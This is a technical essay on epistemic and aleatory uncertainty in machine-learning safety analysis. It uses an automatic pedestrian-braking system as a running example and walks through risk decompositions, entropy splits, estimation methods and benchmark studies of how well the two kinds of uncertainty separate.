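# Epistemic and aleatory uncertainty as sources of risk in machine learning safety analysis

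## Safety analysis, learned components and two kinds of uncertainty

Safety analysis is the part of engineering that works out how a machine could hurt people, how likely and how serious each injury would be, and what the designers should change. Engineers developed its methods for aircraft, reactors, railways and cars, where people specify in advance what each part must do. Many newer machines also contain a *learned component*, a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data instead of writing it as rules, such as the neural network that looks for pedestrians in a car's camera images. Nobody can check such a part rule by rule, so an analyst has to judge what it will do on untested inputs. That judgement involves two kinds of uncertainty. *Aleatory uncertainty* comes from variation in outcomes that remains even when the probabilities are fully known. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not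 knowing something that people could in principle find out, such as the probabilities themselves.

### Hazard, harm and risk

Much of the vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft safety standards. Harm means injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The probability depends on how often people are exposed to the hazard, how often something then goes wrong, and whether anyone can still avoid or limit the harm.

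Analysts need a single number to calculate with risk, and they often use the expected cost of harm, averaged over the situations the machine meets in operation. In an invented example, a pedestrian steps into the path of a self-braking car on one trip in 10,000. The braking system fails to detect one such pedestrian in 20, and the driver stops in time in half of those cases. So the car hits someone on 1/10,000 × 1/20 × 1/2 of its trips, or 2.5 trips per million. The risk per trip is that fraction multiplied by the cost of a collision.

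ISO/IEC define safety as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable", so a safe machine can still hurt someone. How much risk is tolerable depends on what the machine is used for and on the values of the society that uses it. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (US National Academies, 2025) gives the example of an aircraft, for which the tolerable risk differs between commercial and military service.

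The analysis itself runs in a loop:

1. Identify the likely users and everyone else the machine could affect.
2. Describe the intended use, and the misuse that one can reasonably foresee.
3. Identify each hazard, from installation through operation and repair to disposal.
4. Estimate the risk from each hazard and compare it with the tolerable level.
5. Where the risk is too high, change something and estimate again.

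Designers should first try to remove the hazard from the design. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings to users last, because guards fail and people ignore warnings. In many industries, the developers then assemble a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the remaining risk is tolerable in the conditions they have described.

### A car that brakes for pedestrians

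Automatic emergency braking is a convenient system for trying out these ideas because it is small enough to describe in full and already common. IIHS, a research institute that car insurers fund, reports in *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) that twenty carmakers now fit it to nearly all the vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds that they sell in the United States. Today's systems can typically detect pedestrians, but not reliably in all conditions. In preliminary tests of 2025 models by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, they had trouble at high speed and in low light. In *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, of 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving a stricter requirement for large carmakers from 2029 to 2031.

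Carmakers rarely publish their designs. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, did publish one, together with a safety case for its learned component. SMIRK is an open-source pedestrian braking system that runs in a driving simulator. A signal travels through it as follows:

1. The radar detects an object ahead. Software calculates the time to collision, assuming that the car and the object both keep their present motion.
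2. If that time is under four seconds, the software sends the latest camera image to the pedestrian detector, a neural network, which reports whether the image shows a pedestrian.
3. If it does, a second neural network, the anomaly detector, checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A short set of hand-written rules screens out the physically absurd, such as a flying pedestrian.
5. An "uncertainty manager" combines these results. If its confidence exceeds a threshold, it alerts the brake manager.
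6. The brake manager signals the brakes, which in this first version always act at full power.

A car like this is a *cyber-physical system*, which joins software, sensors and actuators (here the brakes) to a physical process. The designers state its *operational design domain*, the conditions in which they mean it to work. SMIRK's domain is deliberately limited to single-lane country roads in clear daylight, with speeds up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian.

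Borg and colleagues identified two hazards in a workshop. The system might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking. They rated a missed pedestrian as very severe but easy to control, since the driver can still brake. Ghost braking can also kill, and they judged that a driver would have no chance to counteract it. Raising the confidence threshold reduces ghost braking but makes the system miss more pedestrians.

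Both hazards can occur without a malfunction. The camera, computer and brakes can all work as designed while the detector mistakes a person for part of the background. The older automotive safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, while the newer ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is insufficient. Most problems with learned components fall under the newer standard.

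### Fitting the detector to examples

Engineers train the pedestrian detector by *supervised learning*, supplying examples together with the right answers. Each example is an image $x$ with a correct label $y$, such as "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The detector is a function $h$ that turns an image into a prediction $h(x)$. A loss function $L(h(x), y)$ measures how wrong the prediction is. In the simplest case, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

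What the engineers would like to make small is the *prediction risk*, the average loss over everything the detector could meet:

$$R(h) = \sum_{y \in \mathcal{Y}} \int_{\mathcal{X}} p(x,y)\, L(h(x),y)\, dx$$

Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the *input space*, the set of all inputs the detector could receive, and $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of possible labels. The density $p(x,y)$ describes how often image $x$ and label $y$ occur together, so common situations weigh heavily in the average and rare ones hardly at all. Nobody knows $p$ for a real road, and so nobody can compute $R(h)$. Training algorithms work with a substitute, the average loss over the $m$ examples in the training set, usually called the *empirical risk*:

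$$\hat{R}(h) = \frac{L(h(x_1), y_1) + L(h(x_2), y_2) + \dots + L(h(x_m), y_m)}{m}$$

A detector that gets 20 of 1,000 training images wrong has an empirical risk of 0.02. Training adjusts the numbers inside the network, often millions of them, to lower the empirical risk.

The substitute is good under two conditions. The examples must be drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the detector will receive on the road, and there must be enough of them for the complexity of the functions the network can represent. With too few examples, a network can fit its training images almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

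Even a well-fitted network makes mistakes often by the standards of safety engineering. The National Academies committee points out that an error rate of 5% counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while safety standards require failure rates below one in a billion in critical subsystems. The comparison is rough, because one misread image does not amount to a failure of the whole machine. At 70 km/h, SMIRK's car covers about 78 metres in four seconds, during which the detector processes about 40 images of the pedestrian at ten images a second. Borg and colleagues wrote their requirements with this in mind, specifying that in 99% of runs of five consecutive images, the detector may miss a pedestrian in at most one image. However, errors tend to cluster because consecutive images look much alike, so 40 images give much less protection than 40 independent tries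 would.

### A fair die and a loaded die

When players roll a die they know is fair, each face has a one in six chance, and no record of earlier rolls will help them predict the next one. This is aleatory uncertainty (many machine learning authors write "aleatoric"). It depends on what the players can observe, since somebody who measured every detail of the throw might predict the result better.

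Suppose someone has loaded a die by an unknown amount, and 60 rolls produce 15 sixes. The best estimate of the probability of a six is 25%, with a standard 95% interval from about 14% to 36%. After 6,000 rolls and 1,500 sixes, the interval narrows to between 24% and 26%. The extra rolls reduce epistemic uncertainty, which here is the players' ignorance of the loading. The next roll is still about as hard to predict as before, because the aleatory uncertainty remains. A pedestrian detector also involves both kinds of uncertainty. Engineers do not know exactly how often it fails at dusk, and even if they did, they could not say whether it will fail on a particular evening.

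Gruber, Schenk and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, trace the terms "aleatory" and "epistemic" to two historical views of probability, as the stable frequency of an event and as a degree of belief. Modelling specialists later applied the terms to kinds of uncertainty, and machine learning researchers adopted them from that field.

### Safety as the reduction of both

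*On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) brought epistemic uncertainty into this discussion by defining safety as the minimisation of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for harmful outcomes. In this definition, an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a collision counts but a badly chosen advertisement does not. Risk is the expected cost when the probabilities of outcomes are known. Under epistemic uncertainty, those probabilities are unknown or only partly known. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) had already described safety as reducing "the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected harms".

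Aleatory uncertainty has no separate place in this definition. It sits inside the risk term, where known probabilities meet known costs.

The idea came from safety engineering. In *Principles of engineering safety*, Möller and Hansson (2008) collected 24 principles that engineers use and found that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important parts of them easier to understand. Möller's thesis, *Safety and decision-making*, makes the stronger argument that defining safety only as lower risk cannot fully account for several of these principles. For example, engineers build a crane to hold several times the heaviest load they expect because their calculations might be wrong. If they trusted their probabilities completely, much of that extra strength would add very little benefit.

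Two cars could each have an estimated risk of one collision per million trips, with one estimate based on a billion trips and the other on a few thousand simulator runs. The ISO/IEC definition rates the cars as equally safe if the estimates are taken at face value, whereas Varshney and Alemzadeh's definition rates the first car as safer.

Some decision theorists would object that the extra term is unnecessary, because one can assign a probability to each possible loading of the die and average over them to get a single chance for the next roll. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge this view but keep the distinction. I think Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) give a better reply in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, where they argue that the usefulness of the distinction depends on what the decision-maker can still do. Someone who must choose at once may have no use for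 it, but it is useful to someone who can postpone the choice or gather more information first. A car four seconds from a pedestrian has almost no time to do either, while its engineers can do both a year before launch.

Varshney and Alemzadeh grant that minimising average loss makes harm less likely, but they consider it too weak a goal, partly because the loss function measures the distance between a prediction and a label and takes no account of injuries. Suppose two detectors each fail on 20 images in 1,000. One misses people walking away from the road, whom the car would never hit, and the other misses people crossing in front of the car. Their average loss is identical. A cost function can distinguish them only if it depends on the situation $x$ as well as on the prediction and the label.

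Using the average also assumes that the training examples come from the distribution the system will encounter in use. They may not, and sometimes nobody can determine which distribution they came from. Even when the distribution is right, the training set may contain few or no examples of rare situations.

Finally, an average describes long-run behavior, and a safety-critical system may make only a few predictions that matter. A detector with a prediction risk of 0.01 makes one error per 100 independent predictions on average, but in about 8% of such runs it will make three or more. Varshney and Alemzadeh group this variation with epistemic uncertainty, but it is better described as aleatory because it would remain even if every probability were known exactly.

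Their definition leaves three questions open for the braking car. Are gaps in the training data the main source of risk, so that engineers should put most of their effort into finding and filling them? What could still go wrong if they filled every gap? And should the analyst study the detector by itself, or the whole car with its driver and the road?

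## How epistemic and aleatory uncertainty are defined and measured

To find out whether gaps in the training data are the main source of risk, researchers must first separate the errors that better knowledge would remove from those that would remain. They do this by dividing either a detector's prediction risk, averaged over all its inputs, or the uncertainty of a single prediction. Dividing the risk gives clearer definitions, but nobody can calculate the parts for a real road. Software can calculate the parts of a single prediction's uncertainty, but only from the models' outputs.

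### Dividing the prediction risk

Training picks one function from a class $\mathcal{H}$, which contains everything that a network of a given design can represent. Write $h^*$ for the best predictor of any kind, $h_{\mathcal{H}}$ for the best one in the class, and $\hat{h}$ for the one that training actually delivers. With $R$ for the prediction risk, as before:

$$R(\hat{h}) = \underbrace{R(h^*)}_{\text{Bayes risk}} + \underbrace{R(h_{\mathcal{H}}) - R(h^*)}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - R(h_{\mathcal{H}})}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

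The extra terms cancel, so the equation always holds. The *Bayes risk* is the lowest prediction risk that any predictor can reach from the given inputs. The *approximation error* is the risk added when the class is too limited to contain the best predictor. The *estimation error* is the risk added by having too little data to find the best member of the class. In practice, it also includes the error added when training stops at an imperfect solution.

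Suppose a car's only sensor measures heat and reports objects as cold, warm or hot equally often. Pedestrians make up 10% of the cold objects, 90% of the warm ones and 20% of the hot ones, most of which are engines. The best rule reports a pedestrian only for warm objects. In 300 encounters, it misclassifies an average of 10 cold, 10 warm and 20 hot objects, so the Bayes risk is 40/300.

If the engineers allow only rules with a single cut-off, of the form "a pedestrian if at least this hot", the best cut-off is "warm". That rule also reports a pedestrian for every hot engine, so it gets 10 + 10 + 80 = 100 wrong. The approximation error is the 60 beyond the 40 that any rule using these inputs would get wrong. With only a handful of training examples, few of them warm, training might produce the rule "never a pedestrian", which gets 10 + 90 + 20 = 120 wrong. The additional 20 are estimation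 error. More examples would remove the 20, and a second cut-off would remove the 60. Neither would reduce the remaining 40, but adding a camera might, because it would change the inputs.

In the usual reading, the Bayes risk is aleatory and any risk above it is epistemic. *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) follows this reading but also divides the Bayes risk itself for predictors that receive ambiguous requests, since part of that risk disappears once the requester explains what they meant.

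Gruber and colleagues point out that some authors write "approximation uncertainty" for what statisticians call estimation error. The equation assumes that the detector's inputs in operation follow the same distribution as its training data. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026) count distribution shift as another epistemic component because it concerns ignorance about where the model is valid. They warn that whether an uncertainty estimate rises under such a shift depends on the method.

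### Dividing the entropy of one prediction

*Entropy* measures how evenly a prediction spreads its probability over the possible labels. For probabilities $p(y)$ it is

$$H[p] = -\sum_{y} p(y) \log_2 p(y)$$

in bits. A yes-or-no prediction has an entropy of 0 bits when it is certain and 1 bit at fifty-fifty.

Many different networks can fit the same training data about equally well, and the split makes use of their disagreement. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, set it out for neural networks:

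$$\underbrace{H\big[\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\, H\big[p(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{I(y; \theta \mid x, D)}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

Here $x$ is the input, $y$ its unknown label, $D$ the training data, and $\theta$ all the adjustable numbers inside one network. That network's prediction is $p(y \mid x, \theta)$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\theta}$ is an average over networks, each weighted by how plausible it is given $D$.

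The average entropy is the uncertainty that would remain on average if the correct $\theta$ were known, so Depeweg and colleagues treat it as aleatory. They treat the rest of the uncertainty, the mutual information $I$, as epistemic. $I$ is large when individual networks make confident predictions that contradict each other. It also equals the expected information gained about $\theta$ from learning the true label of $x$.

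Take two equally weighted networks that each output a probability that an image shows a pedestrian:

| Outputs of the two networks | Average output | Total entropy (bits) | Average entropy, read as aleatory | Mutual information, read as epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

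For outputs of 0.1 and 0.9, each output has an entropy of −0.1 × log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 × log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits. Their average, 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit, and the difference of 0.53 bits is the mutual information. A car that received only the average could not distinguish the first three cases.

When both networks output 0.01, the total is close to zero and the epistemic part is exactly zero, even if a person is standing in the road. When both output 0.5, the formula gives 1 bit of aleatory uncertainty, whether the networks are well trained and the image is truly ambiguous or they have learned nothing about such images. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) describe the underlying limitation in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*. The total has a fixed maximum, so an aleatory estimate at that maximum forces the epistemic estimate to zero.

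The entropy split is closely related to the risk split. Under logarithmic loss, a predictor's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true label, and the Bayes risk at an input is the entropy of the true distribution over labels there. This distribution is unknown, so *From Risk to Uncertainty* (2024) derives the familiar entropy measures by substituting the models' own predictions for it.

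*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives both parts of the entropy split together with a third term that the split leaves out. This term, "external grounding", measures the distance between the models and reality, and calculating it generally requires knowing the true distribution. When two networks confidently agree on a wrong answer, external grounding accounts for nearly all of the risk.

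For predictions that are numbers, such as the distance to a pedestrian, Depeweg and colleagues split the variance instead:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y \mid x, \theta)\big]}_{\text{aleatory}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_{\theta}\big(\mathbb{E}[y \mid x, \theta]\big)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

If one network predicts that the pedestrian is 30 metres away and another predicts 34, each with a noise variance of 1 m², the aleatory part is 1 m². Each prediction is 2 metres from their mean, so the epistemic part is 4 m² and the total variance is 5 m². The standard deviations of 1 metre and 2 metres do not add this way, and combine to about 2.2 metres. Gruber and colleagues observe similarly that in ordinary linear regression, a prediction interval contains both kinds of uncertainty but its width is not their sum.

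### How software estimates the parts

Common practice in deep learning goes back to *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (Kendall and Gal, 2017). For the aleatory part, Kendall and Gal gave the network a second output. Besides a prediction $\hat{y}_i$ for example $i$, it produces a noise variance $\hat{\sigma}_i^2$, and training minimises the average of

$$\frac{(y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{2\hat{\sigma}_i^2} + \frac{1}{2}\log \hat{\sigma}_i^2$$

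A larger noise variance reduces the penalty for errors in the first term of the loss but increases the second term. If the network is typically off by 3 metres on some type of image, the loss is lowest when $\hat{\sigma}_i$ is 3 metres. The network can therefore learn a noise level for each input without noise labels.

The epistemic part requires a collection of plausible networks. Finding the exact probability of every possible $\theta$ is out of reach for a large network, so Kendall and Gal used an approximation called Monte Carlo dropout:

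1. During training, switch off a random selection of the network's units at each step.
2. Keep the random switching on after training, and run the same image through the network many times. Kendall and Gal used 50 runs.
3. Average the noise variances from these runs to get the aleatory estimate.
4. Calculate the variance of the predictions across the runs to get the epistemic estimate.

Other Bayesian approximations replace the random switching with another way of drawing plausible networks. A Laplace approximation, for example, fits a bell curve around the trained values of $\theta$ and samples from it. For a *deep ensemble*, which is simpler, engineers train several networks, perhaps ten, on the same data from different random starting points and treat them as equally plausible. When classifying an image, they average the networks' probabilities, take the entropy of that average, and subtract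 the average of the networks' separate entropies, as in the two-network example.

Repeated runs take time. Kendall and Gal's network needed 150 milliseconds per image on 2017 hardware, and 50 dropout runs often made such a network 50 times slower. That would be 7.5 seconds per image, too slow for SMIRK, which starts checking for a pedestrian less than four seconds before a collision. The learned noise output adds almost no time.

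Kendall and Gal also tested whether their estimates were consistent with the definitions. They trained a network to estimate distances, using a quarter, half and then all of Make3D, a set of photographs with laser-measured depths. As the training data grew, the mean epistemic variance fell from 7.73 to 4.38 to 2.78, while the aleatory variance stayed near 0.5. When they tested the network trained on the full set on photographs of indoor rooms, the epistemic variance rose to 4.87 and the aleatory variance hardly changed.

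They concluded that aleatory uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar inputs. Their results for a second task, labelling every pixel of a road scene, fit that conclusion less well. The epistemic score rose more than eightfold on the indoor photographs, as it should, but the aleatory score also more than doubled, from 0.11 to 0.26.

### Testing whether the two estimates separate

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, still treats total uncertainty as the sum of a model part and a data part. The sum is useful only if each estimate tracks its own kind of uncertainty. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh made the first large comparison, with 19 methods on two sets of labelled photographs, ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories, and the smaller CIFAR-10, which has ten. Twelve of the methods allow the entropy split.

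For each of these, they calculated the rank correlation between the two estimates, which is 1 when the images are in the same order under both and 0 when the orders are unrelated. On ImageNet-1k, the correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them, so an image with a high aleatory score nearly always had a high epistemic score too.

Some of the correlation between epistemic and aleatory estimates is legitimate, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet, so a network has less chance to learn them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated that this explains a correlation of at most 0.45. The problem also occurs outside image recognition. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), the rank correlation between the two estimates reached 0.91 for one Bayesian network.

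De Jong and colleagues object that correlated estimates do not prove a failure to separate the two kinds of uncertainty, because if the true uncertainties are correlated, accurate estimates must be too. They also point out that a score for total uncertainty would track both kinds, so it would pass any test that checked only whether an estimate tracks its own kind. They therefore varied one kind at a time. They varied epistemic uncertainty by training networks on 1% to 100% of the data, and aleatory uncertainty by randomly swapping the labels of 0% to 100% of the examples. Each estimate should change when its own kind of uncertainty is varied and stay the same when the other is.

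Both experiments used pictures of clothing, chemical measurements of wines, recordings of brain signals and the CIFAR-10 image dataset. The loss of accuracy that each change caused served as a stand-in for the true uncertainty. With the entropy split, each estimate generally reacted to the experiment designed to change it, but it also reacted to the other one. On CIFAR-10, the aleatory estimate usually rose as the training set grew, when it should have stayed level.

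De Jong and colleagues summarised the results with an error score, where 0 means perfect separation. The entropy split averaged between 0.36 and 0.46, depending on how they sampled the networks. The learned noise output, adapted to classification, did worse, scoring 0.51 to 0.73.

Their best case was an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet-1k. Its epistemic estimate correlated at 0.97 with the accuracy lost to smaller datasets and almost not at all with the accuracy lost to label noise. The aleatory estimate still failed, with an unwanted correlation of about 0.95 in magnitude. Separation was also poor when they adapted ImageNet-trained networks to CIFAR-10, and the error score rose from 0.33 to 0.55. Many engineers build detectors this way, so a good result for networks trained from scratch may not carry over to theirs.

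These experiments show that the estimates mix the two kinds of uncertainty, but not why. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Position*, trace much of the problem to bias, meaning errors that all the plausible networks share. They used an existing artificial problem in which a curve wiggles rapidly on the left, where the data have almost no noise, and runs smoothly on the right, where the data are noisy. A correct method would report mostly epistemic uncertainty on the left. They trained a deep ensemble whose members all made the same error of missing the wiggles. Because the networks agreed, the epistemic estimate there was low. The noise output included the shared error, so the aleatory estimate was high.

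If the true noise in a distance has a variance of 1 m² and every network in an ensemble places the pedestrian 3 metres too far away, the learned noise variance tends towards 1 + 3² = 10 m². Someone who read all of that as irreducible noise would give up on an error that better training could remove. Jiménez and colleagues add that comparing ensemble members trained on the same data shows only how much the result depends on the training run, not how much it would change with a different dataset.

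None of these studies could compare an estimate with the true epistemic uncertainty of an individual input. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026) made this possible by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating the outcomes from functions and noise they chose. They could then calculate which functions remained plausible after any training sample. They define epistemic uncertainty as the variance among those plausible functions plus the squared distance between those functions' average and the system's actual prediction. The second term covers the bias that Jiménez and colleagues describe.

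In tests of 17 methods on 312 tasks, the rank correlation between estimated and true values ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatory uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. Every method matched the variance among plausible functions better than it matched the full epistemic uncertainty, so the estimates again missed bias.

Their results are more favorable to the entropy and variance splits in one respect. The true aleatory uncertainty and the true variance among plausible functions had an average rank correlation of 0.42. The two estimates from an ordinary ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true quantities. The two estimates from the worst method, a kind of decision-tree model, had a correlation of 1.00.

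This is the best evidence so far that some methods can partly separate epistemic from aleatory uncertainty. However, all the tasks involved predicting a number from a table of measurements, which is very different from finding a pedestrian in a camera image.

### What a safety analyst can read off a score

An uncertainty score is more useful for ranking inputs than for estimating risk. Half a bit of epistemic uncertainty cannot be converted into a number of collisions, because the score does not measure injuries and the models may be wrong in ways it does not capture.

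A high epistemic score is a good reason to collect and label more images of the same kind. Depeweg and colleagues tested this on three small artificial problems by letting a program choose which examples to add to its training set. In two of them, choosing by the epistemic score led to clearly better predictions than choosing by total uncertainty, and in the third it made little difference. In one problem, the score was highest in a region that was especially hard to learn, although data were scarcer elsewhere, so a program that chose the region with the fewest examples would have missed it.

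A high aleatory score is harder to act on. Brando, Serra and colleagues suggest in *Standardizing the Probabilistic Sources of Uncertainty* (2023) that when aleatory uncertainty dominates, the inputs probably lack some relevant variable. For the braking car, that would be a reason to add a sensor. But the same score can come from an error the networks share, so the engineers should first try a more flexible network or more data. If the score then falls sharply, at least part of it was not aleatory.

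The greatest danger is trusting a low epistemic uncertainty score. Brando and colleagues show an ensemble whose members agree closely in a region with very little data, only because they all continue the surrounding trend in the same way. They therefore treat unfamiliar inputs as a separate source of uncertainty, which can be estimated from the inputs alone.

Wizgall and colleagues found a similar weakness when they trained 17 methods on the chemical measurements of white wines and checked whether red wines received higher epistemic uncertainty scores. Seven of the methods ranked a random red wine above a random white one at least 96% of the time. Telling the two apart was easy because most red wines lie far from the training data.

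When the comparison included only red and white wines at equal distances from the training data, the best method scored 67%, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier trained to distinguish the colours reached 95%, so the data contained enough information to tell them apart. A pedestrian detector could fail in the same way on an image that combines familiar features in a new way, such as a person in ordinary clothes in an unusual posture.

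One remedy is to measure the two kinds of uncertainty separately instead of deriving both from a single formula. Mucsányi and colleagues combined an ordinary network's uncertainty score with a separate measure of how far an image lies from the training data, and the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15. SMIRK similarly runs an anomaly detector alongside its pedestrian detector. The distance measure was the best measure for recognising distorted images when it had been tuned on distortions of the same strength, but it lost its lead when the strength changed. An analyst should therefore ask which unfamiliar inputs the engineers used to tune such a detector.

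De Jong and colleagues conclude that separated scores are "not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box" and recommend testing them in the setting where people will use them. Engineers can repeat the two experiments on their own detector by retraining it on fractions of the data and then with deliberately wrong labels. A good result would support using the scores to plan data collection, but it would not show that the score for any one image is right, because both experiments average over a whole dataset.

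## Whether the line between the two kinds is fixed

Wizgall and colleagues could compare software's estimates with the true split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty only because they had chosen the functions and the noise themselves. Engineers building a real car can add data, replace sensors or enlarge the network, and each change may shift some of the error from one category to the other. If so, calling an error irreducible makes sense only if one also states what may and may not change.

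### Labels that depend on the analyst

Structural engineers faced this question before machine learning researchers did. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009) calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. The label therefore depends on what the modeller expects to be able to do, so two modellers with different budgets can label the same uncertainty differently without disagreeing about the physics. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen still consider the labels useful in practice.

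Douglas (2017), in *Transfer of aleatory to epistemic uncertainty within earthquake ground motion prediction*, shows that variability in ground motion predictions moves from aleatory to epistemic as prediction methods become more sophisticated. For example, a simple formula might treat the difference in shaking between two towns as random scatter. A more detailed formula for the same ground would treat that difference as epistemic, because it gives each town's ground its own value, which is unknown until somebody measures it.

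The choice affects how engineers spend their time. One committee's method for estimating earthquake hazard requires analysts to treat the two kinds separately. According to *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a National Academies Press review chapter, much if not most of the effort in such an analysis would go into handling uncertainty.

A coin toss is a simple test of Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's view. Before the toss, a player who knows the coin is fair gives heads a probability of one half, and the uncertainty is aleatory. Once the coin has landed under somebody's hand, the result is fixed, but a player who has not looked still gives heads one half and would accept the same bets. The uncertainty now seems epistemic, because nothing random remains.

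After the toss, somebody can lift the hand covering the coin. If the rules forbid this until the players have bet, they are no better off than before the toss, and for that bet they may as well call the uncertainty aleatory. A million records of earlier tosses would not help them, but one glance at the coin would resolve the uncertainty. A car approaching a parked van has the same problem. Either a pedestrian is standing behind the van or not, and the car's own camera cannot show which, but a camera across the street could.

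A second test uses two classes that overlap in one measurement and separate when engineers add another. Suppose a heat sensor has to distinguish pedestrians from signposts. A signpost has the temperature of the air, and a pedestrian's clothing is always 10 degrees warmer:

| Air temperature | Signpost reading | Pedestrian reading |
|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 5 °C | 15 °C |
| 15 °C | 15 °C | 25 °C |
| 25 °C | 25 °C | 35 °C |

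Suppose each of the six combinations occurs 100 times in 600 encounters. Readings of 5 and 35 degrees are unambiguous. Readings of 15 and 25 degrees make up 400 encounters, half of them with pedestrians, so even the best rule gets 200 wrong. More training examples cannot reduce these errors, but adding an air thermometer would eliminate them, because subtracting the air temperature from the reading identifies every pedestrian. The air temperature alone would not reveal whether a pedestrian is there.

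*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty, likewise notes that measuring further features can reduce aleatory uncertainty. The thermometer also creates some epistemic uncertainty for a while, because the network must learn what each pair of temperatures means and has fewer examples of each pair than it had of each ambiguous reading.

These tests support Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, but their definition makes the label depend too much on what the analyst can imagine. The 200 errors in 600 encounters with the heat sensor alone are a fact about the sensor and the road. Yet an analyst who never thought of a thermometer would call those errors aleatory, while a colleague who did would call them epistemic. Basing the label on the changes a project permits is safer than basing it on the changes one analyst foresees.

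### Epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data cannot reduce

One might still hope for a fixed line once the inputs are fixed. Epistemic uncertainty would then be whatever more training data can remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call it the reducible part of the total, and Kendall and Gal wrote of uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data". Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that this definition is inconsistent with the standard measure, the mutual information from the entropy split. The proof needs only a tiny example:

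1. Each input is either 0 or 1. One can picture 0 as day and 1 as night.
2. A hidden bit $J$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and then stays fixed.
3. By day, every label is a fair coin flip, whatever the value of $J$.
4. At night, every label equals $J$.
5. All the training data come from the day, and the task is to predict a label at night.

Without knowing $J$, a predictor can only give the two possible night labels equal probability, so the entropy is 1 bit. Knowing $J$ would remove all the uncertainty, so the aleatory part is 0 bits and the mutual information is 1 bit. By the standard measure, all the uncertainty is therefore epistemic.

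However, the daytime labels follow the same distribution whether $J$ is 0 or 1, so no number of them gives any information about $J$. If "epistemic" means "removable by more training data", the uncertainty about $J$ is not epistemic. With only two kinds available, it would have to be aleatory, but the aleatory part is zero, and a single nighttime label would remove all the uncertainty about $J$.

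Young also analyses a noisy version, in which each night label differs from $J$ with probability 0.1. The split is then 0.47 bits of aleatory and 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty, the same as for two networks with outputs of 0.1 and 0.9. Daytime data still do not reduce the epistemic part. One night label reduces it to 0.21 bits, and ten reduce it to less than 0.01 bits.

A real training set would probably contain a few examples from the neglected region, but very few would help little more than none. Suppose one training example in 100,000 comes from the night. Young's formula then implies that at least a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty remains on average after 78,000 examples, since there is a good chance that none of them comes from the night.

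Young therefore distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty remains even for someone who knows $J$. *Sample-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears with more data from the same source. *Mechanism-reducible* epistemic uncertainty disappears only when the data come from somewhere else. Write $E_{\text{now}}$ for the present mutual information, $E_{\text{same}}$ for what would remain after unlimited data from the same source, and $E_{\text{wider}}$ for what would remain if engineers could also use a stated set of other sources. Then

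$$E_{\text{now}} = \underbrace{(E_{\text{now}} - E_{\text{same}})}_{\text{sample-reducible}} + \underbrace{(E_{\text{same}} - E_{\text{wider}})}_{\text{mechanism-reducible}} + E_{\text{wider}}$$

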